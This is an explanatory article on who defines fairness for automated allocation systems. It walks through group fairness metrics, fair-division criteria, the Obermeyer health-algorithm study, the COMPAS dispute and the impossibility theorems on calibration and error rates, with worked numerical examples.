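# Who Should Define Fairness for an AI System That Allocates Resources, and Whether the System Can Define It

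## What it takes to define fairness for a system that allocates

An allocation system is software that scores, ranks or selects people for a good or a burden that not everyone can receive. Hospitals use such systems to rank patients for donor organs, employment agencies to choose jobseekers for training places, homelessness services to decide which household gets the next flat, and welfare offices to pick which applications an investigator will check. A fairness criterion is a precise condition that an allocation or a prediction must meet to count as fair. Many such criteria exist, and who should receive a good often depends on which one is applied, so somebody has to choose the criterion.

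That choice is part of the value specification, which covers all the value judgments a system acts on, including what it aims at, whom it compares, which criterion it meets and how it weighs conflicts. The problem is older than machine learning. Since the 1960s, psychometricians have studied the fairness of tests used to select students and workers. Economists have long studied how to divide goods, and philosophers debate what people are owed under the heading of distributive justice. With software, whoever builds the system must write the fairness condition down, or at least act as though someone had. Software also opens the possibility that a machine could work out the condition by itself.

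### The parts of an allocation system

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic setting as a public agency with a fixed amount of some resource. Whatever one client receives is unavailable to the others, and there may not be enough for all. The agency needs a distribution rule of the form "give amount R to client X if and only if X has attribute Y." Often nobody can observe Y when the decision is made. An employment agency that wants to help people who would otherwise stay out of work cannot know in January who will still be unemployed in July. But it does know which past jobseekers were still unemployed after six months, so it can fit a model that predicts this from their work histories and personal details, then apply the model to newcomers. Unemployment after six months is the target variable, the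 measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. The agency uses the predictions in its distribution rule and offers training places down the ranked list until they run out.

Each of these parts contains a value choice, starting with the target. A court that releases or detains defendants according to their predicted risk of rearrest leaves out the effect of detention on their children. A college that admits applicants by predicted grades reduces the purposes of higher education to one number. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives both examples and adds that more data does not remove conflicts between goals.

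The prediction depends on what the builders count as evidence, even though it looks more technical. Rearrest data reflect policing as well as crime, so groups the police watch more closely will appear more criminal. Records of loans repaid through banks understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. Some choices about data have little to do with accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose designers set a time limit after which a missed court date no longer counts against a defendant. Old missed dates may well have predictive value, but the designers decided that a person should be able to leave them behind.

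An agency must also decide how to use its predictions. With the same list of predicted unemployment risks, it can offer training to the jobseekers at highest risk, to those in the middle for whom it expects training to make a difference, or to those at lowest risk because they will improve its placement figures. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) therefore argues that calling a prediction fair is misleading before anyone has said how it becomes a decision.

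Even the limit on what the agency can give out reflects an earlier decision about how much to spend and on what. The available options also reflect an earlier decision. A judge who may only detain or release a defendant cannot offer bus fare or a text message with the court date, and no fairness criterion applied to the detain-or-release decision will reveal that a better option was missing.

### Criteria that compare groups

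Most of the criteria in machine learning compare how a system treats groups, such as men and women or ethnic groups. Nearly all of them come from one table that sets predictions against outcomes. Suppose a city can pay off rent arrears for some tenants, and a model flags the tenants it expects to lose their homes within a year. The city first runs the model for a year without acting on it, to see what happens. For 100 tenants in group A the (invented) results are these:

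| Group A | Lost the home | Kept the home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome, is 20 percent. The other quantities differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the model flags: 16 of 100, or 16 percent. Statistical parity is the condition that this share be the same in every group.
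- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the outcome: 4 of 80, or 5 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share missed among people who do have the outcome: 8 of 20, or 40 percent.
- The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the whole group: 4 of 100, or 4 percent.
- The false discovery rate is the share flagged wrongly among those flagged: 4 of 16, or 25 percent.

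Any of these measures becomes a fairness criterion once someone demands that it be equal across groups. If group B also has 100 tenants, but 40 of them lose their homes, and the model again misses 40 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it makes 24 correct flags, 16 misses and 3 wrong flags. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it flags 27 percent of group B and 16 percent of group A. Its false discovery rate is 11 percent for group B and 25 percent for group A, and its false positive share is 3 percent for group B and 4 percent for group A. These differences arise because the groups have different base rates. The false positive share, for example, is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group without the outcome. Some of these criteria can hold together only in special circumstances, so a city that asks for all of them will usually get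 none of them in full.

Choosing a denominator also means choosing whose viewpoint to take. Mitchell and colleagues associate the false positive and false negative rates with the people being assessed. A tenant about to lose her home, for example, cares how likely the model is to overlook someone in her position. The false discovery rate fits the viewpoint of the official, who sees only the flag and wants to know how far to trust it. Statistical parity does not use the outcome, which is a weakness if the recorded outcomes are sound but an advantage if they are badly measured or result from injustice.

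The names of error rates are easy to mix up, even for specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the false discovery rate. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives the usual definition, which is wrong flags divided by the number of people who truly lack the outcome.

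Calibration applies to scores, not yes-or-no flags. It requires that a given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. If 30 percent of the group A tenants with a score of 0.3 lose their homes, then 30 percent of the group B tenants with that score should too. A score can be calibrated for one outcome and badly off for another, which matters a great deal in practice.

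Which error deserves the most attention depends on what a flag leads to, even when the table of errors is the same. In the rent example, a wrong flag gives money to a tenant who would have coped, while a miss may lead to somebody losing their home. If the flag instead sent an inspector to the door, a wrong flag would harm the tenant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point about tools that predict reoffending: an excess of false positives among Black inmates seems unfair to them if the consequence is prison, but not if it is a helpful service.

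### Criteria for dividing goods

Comparing error rates is a narrow reading of fairness, as Endriss (2024) told AI students in the lecture *Fairness*. Economists and philosophers usually ask instead whether a decision adequately balances the interests of the people it affects. They describe each person by a utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle of goods according to how much that person values it, and then compare ways of distributing the bundles.

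Proportionality requires that each of *n* people value her share at no less than 1/*n* of what she thinks the whole is worth. Envy-freeness requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to her own. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) illustrates envy-freeness with five people and a supply of large and small jackets. There are enough jackets for everyone, and everyone can wear either size. But if one person has a small jacket and wants a large one, while another has a large jacket and wants a small one, each envies the other. Swapping the jackets removes the envy and leaves nobody worse off.

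Maximin selects the allocation that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In symbols, this is the allocation *A* with the highest value of min *u<sub>i</sub>*(*A*(*i*)), where *A*(*i*) is the share of person *i*. Endriss calls this minimum egalitarian social welfare and links it to the philosopher John Rawls. The main alternatives maximise the sum of the utilities, in the utilitarian tradition, or their product, an idea that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Suppose one allocation gives two people utilities of 2 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher sum (11 against 8) and the higher product (18 against 16), but maximin selects the second because its worst-off person has a utility of 4 rather than 2.

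Maximin also differs from strict equality. Kuppler and colleagues recall the standard objection that strict equality favors an allocation worth (1, 1) over one worth (1, 10), although nobody gains and one person has nine less. Maximin ranks the two equally, since the worst-off person has 1 in both.

These criteria work well for jackets, food parcels and other goods that come in several units. They help much less when there is one liver and two patients. Whoever goes without receives nothing of value and envies the other, so neither possible allocation is proportional or envy-free. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) points out that the theory of fair division normally gives everyone equal priority, while the central issue for organs or housing is who gets priority and why. Deciding that requires a substantive principle.

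### Who comes first

Need and expected benefit are the two principles that most often compete. The principle of need gives the good to the person who would be worst off without it. Suppose two patients, Ruth and Omar, are waiting for the same liver. Ruth can expect to live one more year without a transplant and six with it, while Omar can expect four years without it and thirteen with it. The liver goes to Ruth on grounds of need, but to Omar on grounds of benefit, because he would gain nine years and she would gain five. Under maximin it also goes to Ruth, because the shorter of the two remaining lives would last four years if she gets it and one year if Omar does. Even if a model predicted all four life expectancies without error, the hospital would still have to choose which principle to follow.

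Expected benefit is also ambiguous. Das distinguishes the person who would be best off after the allocation from the person who would gain most from it. Suppose a third patient, Lena, can expect ten years without the liver and fourteen with it. She would have the best result of the three but the smallest gain. Some selective public schools use the first criterion, admitting already gifted children who would leave with the highest attainment whatever the school contributed. Emergency medicine in wars, or in hospitals short of ventilators, generally uses the second, treating patients in the middle range before those who will recover anyway and those whom treatment cannot save.

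Need can also be defined in more than one way. Kuppler and colleagues distinguish sufficiency, under which a person has a claim only while she is below a threshold everyone should reach, from priority, under which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. An employment agency that follows sufficiency must set the threshold, while one that follows priority must specify how steeply the weight falls as people become better off.

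Transplant services commonly favour sicker patients, even though earlier transplants for less sick patients might give better results overall. Das connects this practice with the harm to social cohesion if people came to feel that society could abandon them. A system that optimised years of life would not account for this reason to prioritise need, because life expectancy does not measure social cohesion.

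Allocating by waiting time gives priority to whoever has been in line longest. This appeals partly because it requires no prediction and is hard to manipulate once the queue exists. But it also rewards people who knew how to join early, and it doesn't help patients whose condition worsens too quickly for them to wait their turn.

Desert-based allocation gives the good to those who have earned it. It requires a desert-base, a feature of the person that others can judge good or bad, such as her contribution, effort or sacrifices. Many philosophers add that she must be responsible for it. Kuppler and colleagues list the usual difficulties: talent is largely luck, luck is hard to separate from effort, citizens disagree about what deserves reward, and a state that enforces one view may be overstepping. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle had to decide who would get dialysis, which was then very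 scarce. Das recounts that it relied heavily on judgments of social worth that leaned towards economic status.

Kuppler and colleagues connect desert to the statistical criteria. They argue that criteria requiring equal treatment of people with the same outcome make sense only where that outcome gives people a claim on the good. If a person who will repay a loan deserves one, then it matters that lenders reject such people at the same rate in every group. If the purpose is to reduce inequality, or to bring everyone above a minimum, equal error rates do not show whether the allocation succeeded.

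A lottery treats equal claims equally by giving them equal chances. A coin toss between Ruth and Omar gives each of them half the liver's value in expectation, a kind of proportionality that no direct allocation could provide. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) adds two arguments that apply to prediction in particular. First, scores are uncertain, so a rule that always picks the top of the list repeats its mistakes against the same people. Second, where many employers or lenders rank applicants in the same way, those near the bottom are rejected everywhere, and the institutions never learn whether the ranking was right. Neither argument requires a lottery among people whose claims clearly differ. If Ruth will die this week and Omar can safely wait for the next liver, there is little reason to toss a coin.

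### A definition set by the choice of target

The best-known example of a value choice hidden in a target variable comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra doctor's appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, they use commercial software to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

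*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the tool's manufacturer measured needs by total medical spending.

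The tool was largely fair when judged by how well it predicted cost. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the score was well calibrated across the two groups. But it greatly understated how sick Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination as likely causes of the lower spending.

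To see how much this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation compared patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no model knows in advance, so the 46.5 percent figure, which has become the study's headline, does not show the effect of retraining the software. The researchers also trained new models, each on a different target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target, 21.0 percent with avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 percent with the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target alone therefore nearly doubled the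 share, although the effect is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Doctors corrected only a little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of the score. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

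Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of target. The programme existed partly to save money, insurers already had the spending data, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. A remedy was therefore available once someone asked what the score was supposed to measure. Until then, the industry had treated the target as a matter of available data and accuracy, and so had decided who counted as needy without any debate about fairness.

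An auditor who took the target as given and tested the tool for calibration would have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, conclude that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to first establish who defined the problem.

### How much of the definition people leave to the system

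Delegation means leaving part of the value specification to the system. At the lowest degree of delegation, the system applies a definition that people have stated in full. A program that sorts a housing list by date of application does this, and so does one that looks for the best overall result within limits a policy-maker has written down. Even then, the system may have to do more than apply the definition mechanically. Endriss shows that finding the maximin allocation is computationally hard in general, even with two people, so a large system may have to settle for an approximation, which can favour some people over others.

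At the next degree, people state the definition and the system estimates the facts it needs. A rule that puts the sickest first requires a measure of sickness, and a rule based on benefit requires a forecast of how each person would do with and without the good. Das notes that this forecast is especially difficult because past allocations may contain few people of a given type who received a given service. The health-care tool was meant to work this way, with the health systems choosing need as the criterion and the software estimating it. But using cost to measure need changed the definition, showing that an estimate of the facts can easily become a decision about values.

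A system can also infer the definition from people's judgments. In preference elicitation, researchers ask people structured questions, often pairwise comparisons in which a person says which of two candidates should have priority. A model learns from the answers how much weight people give to competing considerations, and an aggregation rule, such as a vote, combines many people's judgments into one decision. The designers still choose whom to ask, what to tell them about each candidate and how to combine their answers. The model also reproduces faults in the judgments it learns from. A model fitted to the decisions of the Seattle dialysis committee, for example, would have favoured the well-off.

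In the most extreme case, the system itself defines fairness. An official might give a language model a list of applicants and ask which of them should get help, without mentioning need, benefit or waiting time. Or engineers might have a learning system search for the rule that scores best on an outside measure, such as how many people would vote for that rule. A person still writes the request or picks the measure, but the system sets the weight each consideration receives.

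## The COMPAS dispute and the proofs that fairness criteria conflict

The conflict between fairness criteria became widely known through an argument about American courts. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software from Northpointe, whose products now carry the name equivant. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the county uses the score mainly to decide whether to release them before trial. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that started the argument, American courts use such scores at every stage of a criminal case, beginning with setting bond.

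A courtroom risk score informs decisions about liberty and does not allocate a scarce good. The COMPAS dispute matters for allocation because it prompted mathematics that applies to any prediction about who has some outcome, such as a new arrest, an eviction or a disease.

### Two readings of one table

ProPublica, a news organisation, used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for the two largest groups give these figures:

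| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score of 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium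 or high score.

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, after analysing ProPublica's own data. One of its measures was predictive parity, which requires that flags prove right equally often in every group. The last row of the table shows that the groups are close on this measure, with 63 percent of the flags on Black defendants and 59 percent of those on White defendants proving right. The vendor also pointed to accuracy, measured by how often the score ranks a person who reoffends above one who does not. An earlier Northpointe study found that COMPAS did so for 69 percent of pairs of White defendants and 67 percent of pairs of Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but also nearly the same for both races, at 62.5 and 62.3 percent.

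The two sides argued partly about method. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended one analysis that included people with less than two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019) later reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had made an important error in its data, so the table is better read as the figures the dispute was about than as a settled estimate of reoffending. But the two sides mainly disagreed about what to measure, not about the table's figures. The vendor looked at how many people with the same score reoffended, while ProPublica looked at what scores had been given to people who did or did not reoffend.

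A third team, the criminologist Anthony Flores and his co-authors, argued that the right test was calibration, and found that COMPAS passed. Calibration is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but a calibrated score can violate predictive parity. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and every flagged person has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. If 80 of the flagged people in one group have the higher score, but only 20 in the other do, then 84 percent of the flags will be correct in one group and 66 percent in the other, even though the scores are calibrated in both. For a yes-or-no prediction, calibration guarantees predictive parity. The reverse does not hold, because calibration also requires that unflagged people have the outcome equally often in every group.

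### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the vendor's and ProPublica's figures are mathematically related. Her result uses the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that prove right, or one minus the false discovery rate.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*. The predictor flags all of them except those it misses, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 80 percent, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − *p*)*N*. The group size cancels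 out, leaving

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Nothing in this derivation depends on how the predictor works or what it knows. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both:

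| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Group B has fewer wrong flags and more people without the outcome, so such a person is a quarter as likely to be wrongly flagged in group B as in group A.

In Broward County the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for White defendants. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which contributes 1.38, while its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.85. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable under predictive parity,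 but they did not determine its size or which error rate would show it.

Chouldechova describes three options, each of which gives up equality on one measure. A designer can keep the PPV and the false negative rate equal and let the false positive rates differ, as in the table above. A designer can also keep the PPV and the false positive rate equal and let the false negative rates differ. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5 percent while keeping the PPV at 80 percent would allow only 25 wrong flags, and therefore only 100 correct ones, so the predictor would miss 400 of the 500 people who have the outcome. Or the designer can equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. If both error rates were 20 percent in both groups, a flag would be right 80 percent of the time in group A but only half the time in group B, where there would be 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones.

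Using the real data, Chouldechova calculates that if Black and White defendants had to have the same false positive rate and the same PPV of 59 percent, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28 percent. The conflict is much milder if the PPV may differ between groups. By the identity, giving Black defendants both of the error rates that White defendants had would require a PPV of about 70 percent, 11 points above the figure for White defendants. She finds that even small differences in PPV allow a wide range of error rates, and she suggests that unequal PPVs may be the best of the three options in at least some cases. Using a different cutoff for each group is one way to produce unequal PPVs.

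The severity also depends on the base rates. With the PPV and false negative rate of the invented example, base rates of 50 and 45 percent give false positive rates of 20 and 16 percent, a gap many people would tolerate. Base rates of 2 and 1 percent give false positive rates of about 0.4 and 0.2 percent. The difference is tiny, but people in one group are still twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, so whether this counts as a serious violation depends on whether one uses the difference or the ratio.

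The identity applies to whatever outcome the data record, so the base rates here are rates of arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics according to which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people with no new arrest probably reoffended without getting caught. To the extent that policing accounts for the difference in base rates, it also accounts for the conflict between the fairness criteria. The health-care software had a similar problem because it used spending to measure need.

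### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that stand for probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, every score equals the share of people with that score who have the outcome.
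- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

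The proof is short. Add up the scores of everyone in a group. If the scores are calibrated, the total must equal the number of people who have the outcome, because a hundred people with a score of 0.3 add 30 to the total and include 30 people with the outcome. The average score in the group is therefore the base rate *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then

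(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which is the same as *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, *x* would have to equal both 1 − *y* and a quarter of 1 − *y*. On a graph, these equations are straight lines with different slopes, which meet only where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the outcome then has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

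If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the contradiction disappears. Giving everybody the base rate as a score would then meet all three conditions, although it would not distinguish between people. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee that a model will, because it may have much more information about one group than about the other.

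Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a small error *ε*, then the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the prediction must be nearly perfect, where "nearly" means within some amount *f*(*ε*) that shrinks to zero as *ε* does. The result applies to human judges who estimate probabilities as much as to software, and it holds whether or not whoever assigns the scores knows which group a person belongs to. When base rates differ, statistical parity is also incompatible with calibration, and with the two balance conditions taken together.

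### Keeping calibration and equalising one error

A natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only the error that matters most. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that calibration is compatible with only one such constraint, which may be on false positives, false negatives or a weighted sum of the two.

Pleiss and colleagues use versions of the error rates that apply to scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, *x* in the proof above. The generalised false negative rate is one minus the average score of people with the outcome, or 1 − *y*. Calibration makes the two rates proportional within a group, so they rise and fall together. If nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the higher error, the only way to equalise the error is to make the predictions for the other group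 worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by giving randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group the group's base rate in place of their own score. The scores stay calibrated, and no other calibrated method gives a better result.

Suppose group A has a base rate of 50 percent and generalised false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent each. Group B has a base rate of 20 percent, a generalised false negative rate of 40 percent and a generalised false positive rate of 10 percent. To equalise the false negative rates, the designer replaces the scores of a randomly chosen half of group A with 0.5. Group A's false negative and false positive rates both rise to 40 percent, which widens the gap in false positive rates from 20 points to 30. Nobody in group B benefits. If group B's false negative rate had been 60 percent, the method would have failed, because giving everyone in group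 A a score of 0.5 raises that group's false negative rate to only 50 percent.

Pleiss and colleagues call their method unsatisfactory. They expect most practitioners to object to randomly discarding information about people, particularly in medicine or criminal justice. After testing the method on several datasets, they suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice than seeking a weakened form of both.

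### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that calibration and equal error rates can be achieved together in more cases if each applies to a different thing. They require calibration only from the score, and equal error rates only from the decisions made by applying the same cutoff to everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues had imposed all their conditions on the score, and Chouldechova had imposed hers on the flag.

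This is possible under conditions that a designer can check. The available data must allow the designer to reach the same pair of error rates in both groups. At those rates, the share of flagged people who have the outcome must be at least the cutoff in each group, and the share of unflagged people who don't have it must be higher than one minus the cutoff.

Suppose both of the invented groups of 1,000 have false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent, and the cutoff is 0.5. In group A, 80 percent of flagged people and 20 percent of unflagged people have the outcome, so the designer gives them scores of 0.80 and 0.20. In group B the corresponding shares are 50 and 6 percent, so the scores are 0.50 and 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and the cutoff of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates. With a cutoff of 0.6, nobody in group B would score high enough to be flagged, and the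 designer would have to find different error rates or better data.

This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because a flag is still right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent in group B, and people who have the outcome still get higher scores on average in group A. A drawback is that raising group B's false positive rate from 5 percent in the original example to 20 percent wrongly flags another 120 people. The method generally has to alter some scores at random, although Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar choose the most accurate scores that meet their conditions. With a cutoff of 0.54 on the Broward County data, the method removed the difference in error rates between Black and White defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

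Their other application concerns loans, a good that people want. They used a national household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and simulated a lender that approves only applicants who score above about 0.9. The most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. The adjusted scores brought both figures to 72.7 percent and raised the lender's loss on their scale from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive information out of the model, a common remedy, lowered the approval rates for the two groups to 60.3 and 51.8 percent and raised the loss to 0.591. More informative data made the criteria easier to reconcile here, though the adjustment still took loans away from some creditworthy people with more education.

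Another possibility is to weaken calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a criterion called Spanning that every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning can be met together with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. Whether Spanning is enough for fairness is a moral question, as it is for the criteria in the original theorems.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

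If one of the conflicting criteria has nothing to do with fairness, a system can violate it without being unfair. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* lists the philosophers Brian Hedden and Robert Long among those who deny that a difference in false positive rates is unfair in itself. Hedden thinks calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

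His main argument uses people who carry coins and are divided between two rooms. In a version with invented numbers, the first room has ten people whose coins land heads 90 percent of the time and ten whose coins land heads 10 percent of the time. In the second room, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A predictor is given the exact bias of every coin and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. No predictor could do better or be less prejudiced. The expected result in each room is ten heads and ten tails. But on average the predictor wrongly predicts heads for one of the ten people who get tails in the first room, and for four of the ten in the second. The false positive rates are 10 and 40 percent even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in the second room are harder to predict.

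The example makes it hard to maintain that unequal error rates always show a fault in the predictor, but its implications for defendants or patients are less clear. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Others doubt that calibration deserves its special place. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should differ. Lily Hu points out that a score calibrated by race will not be calibrated for every other group the same people belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. She concludes that such a score does not really mean the same thing for everyone.

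Deborah Hellman defends a more limited role for error rates. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. In Broward County, there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, or about 1.5 to 1, and 349 and 461 among White defendants, or about 0.8 to 1. The difference could mean that the system treats detaining a harmless Black defendant as less serious than detaining a harmless White one, but it could also result from different base rates, even when a court weighs the mistakes identically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman therefore takes an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Her measure can also disagree with a comparison of false positive rates. In the invented groups A and B, those rates were 20 and 5 percent, but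 both groups had one false positive for each false negative.

Error rates also matter because of what a wrong flag does to someone. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, then among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a medium or high score added a year in jail, then among Broward County defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than White defendants, even though the score was calibrated.

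Hedden could accept this and reply that the injustice lies in the penalty, not the prediction. Long leaves room for a similar answer, because in his view fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group, and where that harm differs, the cutoffs should differ too. The distinction between prediction and use is less helpful for an allocation system than it seems, because its designer has to choose both. People also differ in how predictable they are for reasons that don't apply to coins. The philosopher David Grant notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way of showing it. Such a person resembles the people in the second room, but is denied a loan as a result.

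### What the criteria cost when places are limited

The proofs so far don't limit how many people a predictor can flag. An agency with 100 places does have a limit, and each place it gives to one group is unavailable to the other. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies allocation under a fixed capacity. It measures total benefit by the number of places that go to people who truly have the outcome, such as patients with the disease that a specialist is looking for. The price of fairness is the highest total benefit achievable without a fairness criterion, divided by the highest achievable with one.

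They are mainly concerned with cases where the agency has better information about some groups than others. Suppose a clinic has 102 appointments and serves two groups of 10,000 people, each with 200 members who have a treatable disease. Detailed medical records identify the 200 sick people in the first group with certainty, but the second group has no useful records, so everyone in it has the same 2 percent risk. If the clinic only wants to find as many sick people as possible, it gives all 102 appointments to sick people in the first group and finds 102.

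Equal opportunity requires that sick people have the same chance of an appointment in both groups, which means equal false negative rates. To meet it, the clinic must give 2 appointments to the first group and 100 to the second, and it finds 2 sick people in each group, or 4 in all. The price of fairness is 102 divided by 4, or 25.5, and it would be higher if the disease were rarer. Maximin applied to groups, which maximizes the benefit per member of the worse-off group, leads to the same allocation here because the base rates are equal. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price of fairness has no upper limit under either criterion. They also show that, when base rates are equal, both criteria generally give more places to the group that the agency knows less about, which goes further than statistical parity.

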